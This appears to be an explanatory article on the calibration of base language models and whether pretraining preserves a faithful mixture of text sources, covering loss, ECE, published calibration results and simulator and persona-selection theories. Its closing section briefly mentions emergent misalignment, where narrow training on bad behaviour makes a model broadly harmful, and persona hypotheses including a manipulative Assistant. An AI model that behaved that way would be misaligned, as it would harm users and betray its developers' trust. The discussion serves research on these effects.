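# Calibration of base language models and whether pretraining keeps faithful mixtures of continuations

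## Base models, calibration and mixtures of continuations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Pretraining fits the network to an enormous body of text and produces a base model, which predicts text but has no special tendency to answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant.

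Researchers have often found that base models are calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the models' probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, roughly 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 are correct. Post-training tends to remove much of this calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 before and after post-training to illustrate this.

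Some people take this calibration as evidence that pretraining makes a model reproduce the frequencies of the continuations in its training text, and so keeps a faithful mixture of the many kinds of writer behind that text. Others think that calibration follows from the training loss and is weak evidence about mixtures, or that it reflects what the model has learned about the subject of the questions. Judging between these views takes a little probability theory.

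### From tokens to whole texts

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for all but the smallest model. For any context (the tokens so far), the network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their sum gives the next-token distribution, a set of positive probabilities that sum to one. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the context is a sentence about to name the German capital, so "Berlin" should get the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still.

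Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. This is the chain rule:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If a model gives "It's" a probability of 0.2 as the opening of a reply, and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "It's", then the probability that a reply begins "It's Paris" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the next-token distributions together determine the distribution over whole texts, and vice versa. A network that predicts one token at a time therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible texts.

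### What pretraining minimises

Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to lower its cross-entropy loss, also called log loss, on real text. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

Suppose a context occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "yes" 70 times and "no" 30 times. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.357 nats on each "yes" and 1.204 on each "no", for an average of 0.611. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.105 on each "yes" but rises to 2.303 on each "no", and the average is 0.765. A probability of 0.5 gives an average of 0.693, and the average is lowest at 0.7.

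The same thing holds in general. Write $p$ for the true distribution of the next token in some context and $q$ for the model's distribution. Then

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$ is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The other term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. In the yes/no case the entropy is 0.611, and predicting 0.9 instead of 0.7 adds a divergence of 0.154. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by shrinking the divergence. The true next-token distribution, in every context that the corpus contains, is therefore the unique minimiser of the loss, a result that Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state as a proposition in *A Mathematical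 Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. Many other losses lack this property. For example, a loss that counted only wrong top guesses would score 0.7 and 0.9 the same, since the top guess is "yes" either way.

That holds only at the minimum, which real models do not reach. Saunshi and colleagues attribute this to limits in optimisation, data and what the network can express. The last limit is visible in the architecture, which compresses the context into a vector of $d$ numbers and computes every logit from that vector. When $d$ is smaller than the vocabulary, even the best possible choice of vectors guarantees a match only on $d$ weighted sums of the token probabilities. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has a $d$ of 6,144 and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

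The theorem's guarantee can also fail when training data is finite. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) studied image and document classifiers trained on the same log loss and found many of them badly overconfident. A classifier that already gets nearly all of its training examples right can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, but its accuracy on new examples does not justify the extra confidence.

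OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, all measured on the company's own code. The entropy of a fixed dataset doesn't change, so the whole drop in loss is a drop in the models' divergence from the data's distribution. But nobody knows the entropy of the data, so we can't tell from the loss alone how much divergence is left.

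One complication about $p$ itself is that the loss weights each context by how often it occurs. Aboulalaâ shows that the divergence between two distributions over whole texts equals the sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions, each weighted by the frequency of its context. An error in a context that occurs once in a trillion tokens adds almost nothing to the loss, so training does almost nothing to correct it.

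The other is that $p$ describes a corpus, and developers design the corpus. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic, and the team chose the mix based on predicted benchmark scores. The frequencies in the training text can therefore differ from those in human writing. The team follows pretraining with mid-training, which keeps the next-token objective but adds more carefully selected material, including records of AI agents at work, written in the team's chat format. A base model in 2026 may well have been trained on a lot of assistant-like text before post-training starts.

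Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as, again, the log-probability of the response tokens, so this step changes the data but keeps the loss. The next step changes the loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model towards answers that a model of human preferences scores highly, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a similar aim but trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. If "yes" scores higher than "no", the model maximises expected reward by always answering "yes", and it gets no extra reward for matching a frequency of 70%.

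### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$ between 0 and 1, a share $p$ of the predictions it makes with confidence $p$ is correct. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct.

Measuring a language model's calibration requires deciding what counts as a prediction. This is difficult for open-ended questions because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", whose probabilities would have to be added together. The usual solution is to list the possible answers under letters. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ask who the first president of the United States was, offer (A) Barack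 Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, and use the probabilities of the labels, so that a single token stands for each answer.

With finitely many questions, almost no two predictions have exactly the same probability, so researchers group them into bins. Suppose a model answers 1,000 lettered questions, and for each one we record the probability of its top answer:

| Probability of top answer | Questions | Average probability | Share correct | Gap |
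|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average probability, one point per bin. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. In this made-up case the bottom bin lies above it (underconfidence) and the top bin below it (overconfidence). The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of the bins:

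$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the $m$-th of $M$ bins, $n$ the number of predictions, acc the share correct and conf the average probability. For the table this gives 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.07 = 0.046.

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. With all 1,000 questions in a single bin, the same model has an average probability of 0.713, a share correct of 0.691 and an ECE of only 0.022, because underconfidence at some probabilities cancels overconfidence at others. For this reason, *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) warns against treating binned ECE as more than a diagnostic. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equally many predictions in each, so small differences in ECE between two papers may mean very little.

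### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim about a base model's calibration is that it is calibrated on some set of questions. The set matters because a model can be calibrated on trivia and miscalibrated on arithmetic. A model can also be calibrated on a set while knowing very little. If question-setters shuffle the correct answer evenly among four letters, a model that always gives each letter a probability of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated without using the questions at all. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a uniform distribution over whole texts passes a weak calibration test, though it encodes no knowledge of the language.

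Continuation-frequency matching is a much stronger claim. It means that in each context the model gives each continuation the probability with which it follows that context in the training distribution. For example, suppose "yes" follows one context 90% of the time and another, equally common context 50% of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 in both is perfectly calibrated over the pair, even though it is wrong in each context. The error raises the log loss (0.611 nats, against 0.509 for a model that gets both contexts right) but doesn't show in the reliability diagram, which has a single point exactly on the diagonal.

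Some tests that seem more demanding have the same limitation. If a model minimizes the loss, its entropy should equal its loss on the training data. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) checked this on OLMo 2, a family of open models, and found that, on the pretraining mixture, the equality holds for the base models but fails after supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the base models are neither overconfident nor underconfident on average. But the model that gives 0.7 in both contexts would also pass, because its entropy and loss are both 0.611.

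Multicalibration requires probabilities to be calibrated within groups of inputs, which may overlap. This comes closer to calibration for each individual input than average calibration does, but *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) notes that nobody can guarantee calibrated probabilities at the individual level.

Answer calibration compares a model's probabilities with what is correct, while frequency matching compares them with what people wrote. As Aboulalaâ puts it, high probability under the training distribution means "typical, not correct". Suppose 60% of the texts that raise a certain question repeat the same mistake. A model that matches frequencies gives the mistake a probability of 0.6, and on a test made up entirely of such questions, its 0.6 answers would be right 0% of the time. Frequency matching therefore guarantees calibration about what the text will contain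 next, but it guarantees calibration about the truth only so far as the text is reliable.

The strongest claim is that the model keeps a faithful mixture, meaning that its predictions preserve the different possible sources of a text, weight each one correctly, and update the weights by Bayes' rule as the text continues. Suppose 70% of the writers in a corpus answer "yes" to both questions of a two-question survey and 30% answer "no" to both. A faithful mixture gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on the first question and, after a "yes", 1.0 on the second. A model that instead blends the writers into one average respondent gives "yes" 0.7 both times, so 42% of the surveys it generates contain one "yes" and one "no", a combination that no writer in the corpus produced. Its predictions for each question are still perfectly calibrated when pooled over all the surveys in the corpus.

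The averaging model violates frequency matching only in contexts that include the first answer. If a model matched frequencies in contexts of every length, the chain rule would determine its probability for every whole text, and requiring a faithful mixture would add no further constraint on its outputs. Nobody can check that directly, because most long contexts occur once or never, which is too rarely to measure a frequency. Small errors also accumulate with length. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) defines the error as a divergence per token, and an error of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes a visible effect of this accumulation, in which the entropy of generated texts drifts above the model's log loss on human text as the generated texts get longer.

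Most available measurements concern calibration on sets of questions. It is disputed whether these measurements give any support to the claim that base models match continuation frequencies in each context, or to the claim that base models keep a faithful mixture of sources.

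## How well calibrated base models' answer probabilities are

All sides of the dispute accept that base models are "reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks", as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) puts it. The claim rests mainly on results that Anthropic published in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023. Other researchers have since tested calibration in smaller open models, in checkpoints saved partway through pretraining, and on questions without lettered answers.

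### Lettered questions

Kadavath and colleagues tested four Anthropic base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each question had lettered options, and the researchers compared each model's probabilities for the letters with the answer key.

The test therefore uses a single next-token distribution per question. The model doesn't write out an answer, and the test doesn't measure how often each letter follows such a question in the training text. But when a document includes a multiple-choice question and its answer, the answer is presumably right most of the time. A model that predicts such documents well will put most of its probability on the right letter when it can identify it, and will spread the probability across the letters when it is unsure.

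The first results came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups. The 52B model's reliability diagram was close to the diagonal, and calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. Calibration was typically good with no worked examples in the prompt, and better with five. Accuracy and calibration error were not noticeably correlated across tasks, so the good calibration wasn't confined to the tasks where the models were most accurate.

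The largest models were also well calibrated on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages), LogiQA (logical reasoning, which was hard for the models) and TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. If the probability of each letter on TruthfulQA matched how often people assert that answer, popular mistakes would get high probabilities and the calibration curve would fall below the diagonal. The good calibration suggests that, after a lettered question, the models predict what an answer key would contain rather than what people in general would say.

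### Where the same models fail

Calibration was better with lettered options than in BIG-Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out the full text of its choice. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that letters make calibration easier because each option is then a single token.

Replacing option (D) in MMLU with "none of the above" hurt performance more. The new option is correct whenever the original (D) was. Accuracy fell a lot, and the probabilities for (D) became badly miscalibrated, because even the 52B model gave that option too little probability. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model can judge ordinary options by comparing them with each other, whereas "none of the above" requires judging each answer on its own.

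Frequency matching is another possible explanation. "None of the above" may be right less often in real exams than in these rewritten ones, so a model that had learned the real rate would be miscalibrated here. Worked examples should have corrected for that, but performance was no better with 20 of them in the prompt.

The models did better at judging one answer at a time when the question was simply whether it was true. For each BIG-Bench question, the researchers made two true/false items, one with the correct answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong answer. The 52B model was well calibrated on these except near the tails, where it was overconfident: its probabilities close to 0 and 1 were more extreme than the results justified. (Kadavath and colleagues went on to ask the models about answers that they had generated themselves, which is a harder test.)

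### The GPT-4 curve

The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots the pretrained model's calibration on a subset of MMLU. The points lie almost exactly on the diagonal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007.

OpenAI built the chart by pooling the probabilities of all four options, A to D, on every question, so each question contributes four predictions, one of which is correct. Kadavath and colleagues also pooled all the options in their diagrams, but they computed ECE from the top answer only, and they note that this gives a larger ECE.

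An example shows how much larger. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on every question, divides the other 0.1 evenly among the remaining three options, and is right 80% of the time. Its ECE on top answers is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.10. Pooling adds three predictions of 0.033 per question, and 6.7% of these are correct, because the remaining 20% of correct answers are spread over three options. The pooled ECE is then

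$$\tfrac14\times 0.10+\tfrac34\times 0.033=0.05$$

The model and its overconfidence are unchanged, but the measured error is half as large. With $K$ options and a gap of $g$ on the top answer, the same pattern gives a pooled ECE of $2g/K$, so pooling would shrink the error to a fifth of $g$ on a ten-option test.

Pooling the four options also means that an overall average can't show overconfidence. The four probabilities on a question sum to one and exactly one option is correct, so the average probability and the share of options that are correct are both 0.25 whatever the model predicts. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU with five worked examples, so most of the pooled predictions must have been very low probabilities for wrong options, which contribute little error.

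None of this makes the curve wrong, and GPT-4's ECE of 0.007 is very low even for a pooled score. But it can't be compared directly with a top-answer ECE, so a model with a top-answer ECE of, say, 0.04 isn't necessarily six times worse calibrated. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and the make-up of its training data, so outsiders can't compare the curve with frequencies in the corpus.

### Calibration during pretraining

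*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how calibration develops in Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The study measured calibration on three tasks, scoring only the top prediction and using ten equal-width confidence bins.

The first task was next-token prediction at 100,000 randomly chosen positions in text held out from the training corpus. This measures calibration about text directly, since the right answer is the token that came next. Every model had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. During pretraining of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, ECE fell very early and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be calibrated long before it has finished learning.

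Mathematically, this isn't surprising. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* proves that a model's entropy matches its loss once scaling all the logits up or down can no longer reduce the loss, even if the model's predictions are still far from the true distribution.

The second task was to predict the first token of a named entity in Wikipedia text, which tests factual memory. Accuracy and calibration both depended much more on size than in the first task, and the earliest checkpoints did extremely badly.

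The third task was MMLU, with five worked examples. All the Pythia models scored only slightly better than chance, yet ECE fell steadily as size increased. When accuracy is close to 25%, the calibrated probability for the top answer is also close to 0.25, and the larger models' probabilities did move into a lower and narrower range. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models are more aware of what they can't do. A simpler explanation is that they lost an unjustified preference for some answer letters, which could lower ECE even if their probabilities didn't reflect which questions are hard.

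The trend with size mostly held in four other model families, with some exceptions among the original LLaMA models.

### Newer base models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports MMLU results for six more recent base models from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma). Each prompt contained one question with lettered answer options, and the calibration bins had equal width.

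| Base model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 |

These scores look much worse than GPT-4's 0.007, but the comparison probably isn't fair. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their scores as covering all four options, as OpenAI's did, but they look like scores for the top answer only. The evidence is their reported Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. With all options pooled, a model that gave every option a probability of 0.25 would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma 3 4B was right about half the time and was fairly well calibrated, so its score should be clearly lower than that, but it is reported as 0.197.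 For top answers alone, 0.197 is about what one would expect.

The test also seems to have been small. The accuracies of all six base models are whole multiples of 1/285 (62.81%, for instance, is 179/285), which suggests 285 questions, or five per MMLU subject. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of very roughly 0.04 to 0.06 by chance. For example, if a bin contains 35 questions and the model has a 0.7 chance of getting each one right, the share correct will typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.06.

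Five of the six models are at or near that level, so the table gives little reason to think they are miscalibrated. The exception is Gemma 3 27B, which has a higher error than the 4B model in the same family and so is a counterexample to the rule that larger models are better calibrated. The differences within the Llama and Qwen families are too small to support or undermine that rule.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested gave highly calibrated probabilities for lettered answers, and that the badly calibrated ones were all post-trained.

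### Answers without letters

The results are more mixed when the model has to write its answer. Nakkiran and colleagues group sampled answers by meaning and find that nearly all base models are calibrated on short answers, even models with under a billion parameters. But *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports large calibration errors for two Qwen2.5 base models. When asked to name the intent behind each of 500 user requests, the 3B model had an ECE of 0.220 and the 7B model had an ECE of 0.173. Post-training improved calibration for both models but worsened it in five of the eight pairs of base and post-trained models tested.

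This study used the probability of the generated text as the model's confidence and didn't add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer, so a model that splits its probability between two names for the same intent will look less certain than it is. Kadavath and colleagues also found worse calibration when models wrote their answers out in full, so these results are weak evidence of how the same Qwen models would do on multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

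Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, Olmo 3 and Marin, on trivia and biomedical questions with short answers. For each question, they searched for ten high-probability answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the total probability of the top group as the model's confidence.

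On Jeopardy questions, this confidence separated Marin 8B's right answers from its wrong ones very well, with an AUC of 0.886. This means that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 88.6% of the time. AUC measures ranking, not calibration, since halving every probability would leave it unchanged. Adapters that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned to predict correctness, using answers from the checkpoints being tested, reached only 0.890.

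They then kept only the questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. On these, the AUC of the model's own confidence fell to 0.760, against 0.825 for the fine-tuned adapters. The later checkpoint is usually the one that is right, which makes even 0.760 less impressive. On a similar set of TriviaQA questions, a rule that ignored the question and trusted later checkpoints scored 0.783 for the same model. Some of the good performance on the full set therefore seems to come from features of the question, such as how obscure it is, that stay the same while the model's knowledge changes.

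### What "base" now means

Wang and colleagues took their Olmo 3 checkpoints from the main pretraining run. The released Olmo 3 Base was trained further on 100 billion selected tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists instruction data among these tokens, with 5.0% from Flan, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions, and 1.1% from a set made for supervised fine-tuning. By 2023, OpenAI had already included part of the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, in GPT-4's pretraining data.

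If a base model's training text includes many lettered questions followed by correct answers, a good calibration curve on a similar exam reflects ordinary next-token calibration on familiar text. That calibration may not carry over to contexts where the training text has no such answers.

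## The view that pretraining keeps a faithful mixture of sources

The argument for a faithful mixture starts with the training text, which many different people and programs wrote. Knowing who wrote a document would help in predicting the rest of it, so a model that predicts well should infer from the opening what kind of source the document comes from, and spread its predictions over several sources where the opening leaves this unclear. On this view, good calibration on multiple-choice questions is a special case, in which the format suggests that the text comes from people who write answer keys.

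### The mixture formula

Let $s$ stand for the source of a document, which could be an author, a type of author, a genre or a topic. Suppose each source has a share $P(s)$ of the corpus and its own distribution over what comes next. The probability that token $x$ follows context $c$ is then

$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_s P(s\mid c)\,P(x\mid c,s)$$

The first factor is the weight of the source given the context, and the second is the source's own probability for the continuation. The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

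$$P(s\mid c)=\frac{P(s)\,P(c\mid s)}{\sum_{s'}P(s')\,P(c\mid s')}$$

A source gains weight when the text so far is more probable under it than under the others. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the same sum and describes its two parts as inferring a latent variable and conditioning on it. A latent variable shapes the data without appearing in it, and here it can be anything from a writing style to the parameters of a regression task.

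For example, suppose American writers produced 60% of a corpus and British writers 40%. When a word has an American and a British spelling, the Americans use the British one 2% of the time and the British use it 95% of the time, independently for each word. At the first such word in a document, the probability of the British spelling is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.392. If the word is "colour", the probability that the writer is British rises from 0.4 to 0.38/0.392 = 0.97, and the probability of a British spelling at the next such word rises to 0.92. A model that ignored the first spelling would give 0.392 again. Its loss on the second word would average 0.67 nats, compared with 0.23 for a model that used the first spelling.

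Log loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals that of the corpus, which is a mixture of the distributions of its sources. The best possible predictor therefore gives the same probabilities as a reader whose prior for each source is that source's share of the corpus and who updates by Bayes' rule. The sources do not need labels, because failing to account for them already raises the loss.

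The formula only constrains a model's outputs, so a network could produce the right probabilities without storing anything that corresponds to a mixture weight. There are also usually many ways to divide a corpus into sources. Real models stop short of the minimum loss, so how close they come to a faithful mixture is an empirical question.

### Models trained on known mixtures

This view is easiest to check on an artificial corpus, where the researcher knows the sources and their shares. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, invented an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network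 on them without any information about the authors.

Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. These shares are close to the true ones. If the network had blended the authors into one, it would have drawn about half of its propositions from each set. Assuming the sets don't overlap, only one article in 512 would then have used a single set for all ten propositions. The small surplus of O-type articles may come from occasional errors, since one wrong proposition turns an A-type article into an O-type one.

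A linear classifier also identified the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average state for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

This test clearly demonstrates that the mixture was kept, because it measures the sources' shares as well as the consistency of each article. But the case is easy because there are only three sources, none of them is rare, and each is quick to identify.

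Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the mixture formula to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 assigns its highest probability to "Polish" when the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was". Xie and colleagues explain this by supposing that each training document has a latent concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, and that the model infers which concept the examples share. In their theory, every concept is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each.

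The difficulty is that prompts are strange documents. Real biographies go from name to nationality to occupation, whereas the prompt goes from nationality straight to another name. The theorem gives a condition under which the inference works anyway. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the examples and $\theta$ a rival. After $n$ examples, the weight of the rival relative to the right concept is

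$$\frac{P(\theta\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\theta^*\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{P(\theta)}{P(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)},\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{P(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{P(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. At $r_n=-0.5$, a rival that started out equal has a relative weight of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, after ten examples. A sufficient condition is that each example of $k$ tokens provides more evidence against the rival than the unnatural joins between examples can cancel:

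$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the sum of the expected divergence between the two concepts' predictions at each token. The right side bounds the error from the way examples start and from the delimiters between them. If the condition holds for every rival concept, the most probable answer under the training distribution becomes the most probable answer under the correct concept as the number of examples grows.

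Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the training distribution exactly, so their theorem describes a perfect predictor and may not hold for a trained network. It also concerns only the model's top answer. With enough examples, even a model that started with badly wrong weights on the concepts would choose the right one, so the theorem is more informative about updating than about whether the initial weights are right.

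Xie and colleagues built a corpus of about 10 million tokens from five concepts in equal shares, and trained transformers (the architecture behind GPT-3) and LSTMs (an older recurrent design) on it. Both became more accurate as the number and length of the examples in the prompt increased. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, when its transitions were random, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. All three failures are what one would expect if the networks were choosing among sources they had learned.

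The same experiments also show that a low loss doesn't guarantee good inference. These are the results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each:

| Network | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM had a slightly higher loss than the larger transformers but was much more accurate. Xie and colleagues suggest this may be because LSTMs are more similar to hidden Markov models. Prompts of this kind have very low probability under the training distribution, so mistakes on them barely affect the loss. Two models can therefore predict ordinary documents about equally well and still differ a lot in how they weigh sources in an unusual context.

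### From known sources to simulated characters

Nobody knows the sources of web text or their shares, so the case that real base models keep a faithful mixture of them relies on analogy and less direct evidence. Andreas imagines a population of agents with beliefs and desires, who form intentions and write text to carry them out. A language model is then a smoothed version of the distribution of their texts. Suppose the model has generated "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and samples "sentient" as the next word. Few people believe that rutabagas are sentient, but a good continuation now has to fit an author who does. The model doesn't start with a particular author, and each sampled word narrows down who the author could be.

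Two of the results that Andreas reviews come from human-written text. In a recurrent network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing its value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. In the other result, a standard prompt led to truthful answers on TruthfulQA about 38% of the time. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%, although neither prompt contained information about the questions. Results like these are good evidence that models distinguish sources and respond to cues about them, but they don't show that the sources have the right weights. A model that gave conspiracy theorists twice their proper weight would also respond to both prompts.

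Andreas says that current models only approximate his picture. Learning latent variables without labels often converges on the wrong values, and models sometimes contradict themselves within a few sentences, which no coherent author would do.

Simulator theory, which took shape on AI alignment forums in 2022, is a more general version of the same idea. It compares a base model to the laws of physics, and the characters and conversations in its output to objects that move according to those laws. The model (the simulator) supplies a rule for what comes next, and a scene unfolds by repeatedly applying the rule to sample a token and add it to the text. A character in the scene (a simulacrum) can have goals or false beliefs that the rule doesn't have, and the same rule can produce another character with the opposite goals.

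The argument from training again rests on log loss, which favours spreading probability across continuations when a text could continue in several ways. Pretraining also scores the model only on existing text rather than its own output, so it does not directly reward steering a story towards an easily predicted ending.

Most prompts never occur in the corpus, and a model can continue a dialogue between characters nobody has written about. Supporters of simulator theory go beyond the mixture formula here, saying that the model has learned general rules from which it can put together new sources. That may well be true, but there is no observed frequency for such a prompt, so it is much less clear what a faithful mixture would be.

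Critics object that predicting text is a different task from simulating its writer. Suppose a document gives a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) and then the input that produced it. The writer started with the input, but a predictor would have to reverse the hash to find it, and simulating the writer's thinking wouldn't help. Large models also store more information than any single writer has. Defenders reply that the theory describes only a model's outputs, not how the network computes them. This answers the objection but makes the theory nearly a restatement of the training objective, so whether it is true depends on how close a real model gets to the objective's minimum.

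A later forum formulation, very close to the formula, treats a model as something like a mixture distribution over personas, each with its own distribution over tokens. The model's output is the weighted sum of the personas' predictions, obtained by marginalising over the personas. On this account, fine-tuning roughly performs a Bayesian update on the personas' weights. Its proposer finds this high-level picture plausible, though nobody has a detailed account of how a network would implement it.

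### Post-training as an update of the weights

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed this idea into an account of AI assistants, without claiming to have originated it. Their personas include real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. On their account, an AI assistant is a model that simulates one character, the Assistant, in a dialogue with a user.

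In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas. This distribution implicitly contains many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then supplies evidence. When developers train the model to give output $y$ to input $x$, the hypotheses that predicted $y$ gain weight and those that predicted something else lose it. If the update were exactly Bayesian, the new weight of persona $s$ would be

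$$w_{\text{new}}(s)\propto w_{\text{old}}(s)\,P(y\mid x,s)$$

The result is still a distribution, so the Assistant's character can vary with the context and with chance. Marks and colleagues use this to explain some odd experimental results. For example, after other researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, even stating that the United States has 38 states. The persona selection model explains this by treating the bird names as evidence about who is speaking.

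Suppose, for illustration, that a 19th-century writer starts with a weight of 0.001, and each archaic name is 20 times as probable from such a writer as from a modern one. Three names multiply the odds by 8,000 and raise the weight to 0.89. If the starting weight were 0.0001, the same three names would raise it only to 0.44. So if pretraining keeps each persona's proper weight and post-training updates it by Bayes' rule, rare personas should take more evidence to bring out. This prediction matters in the dispute over emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model harmful much more broadly.

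Marks and colleagues don't claim that a persona's weight matches its share of the training text. Their model requires pretraining to produce some distribution over personas, which may or may not be a faithful mixture.

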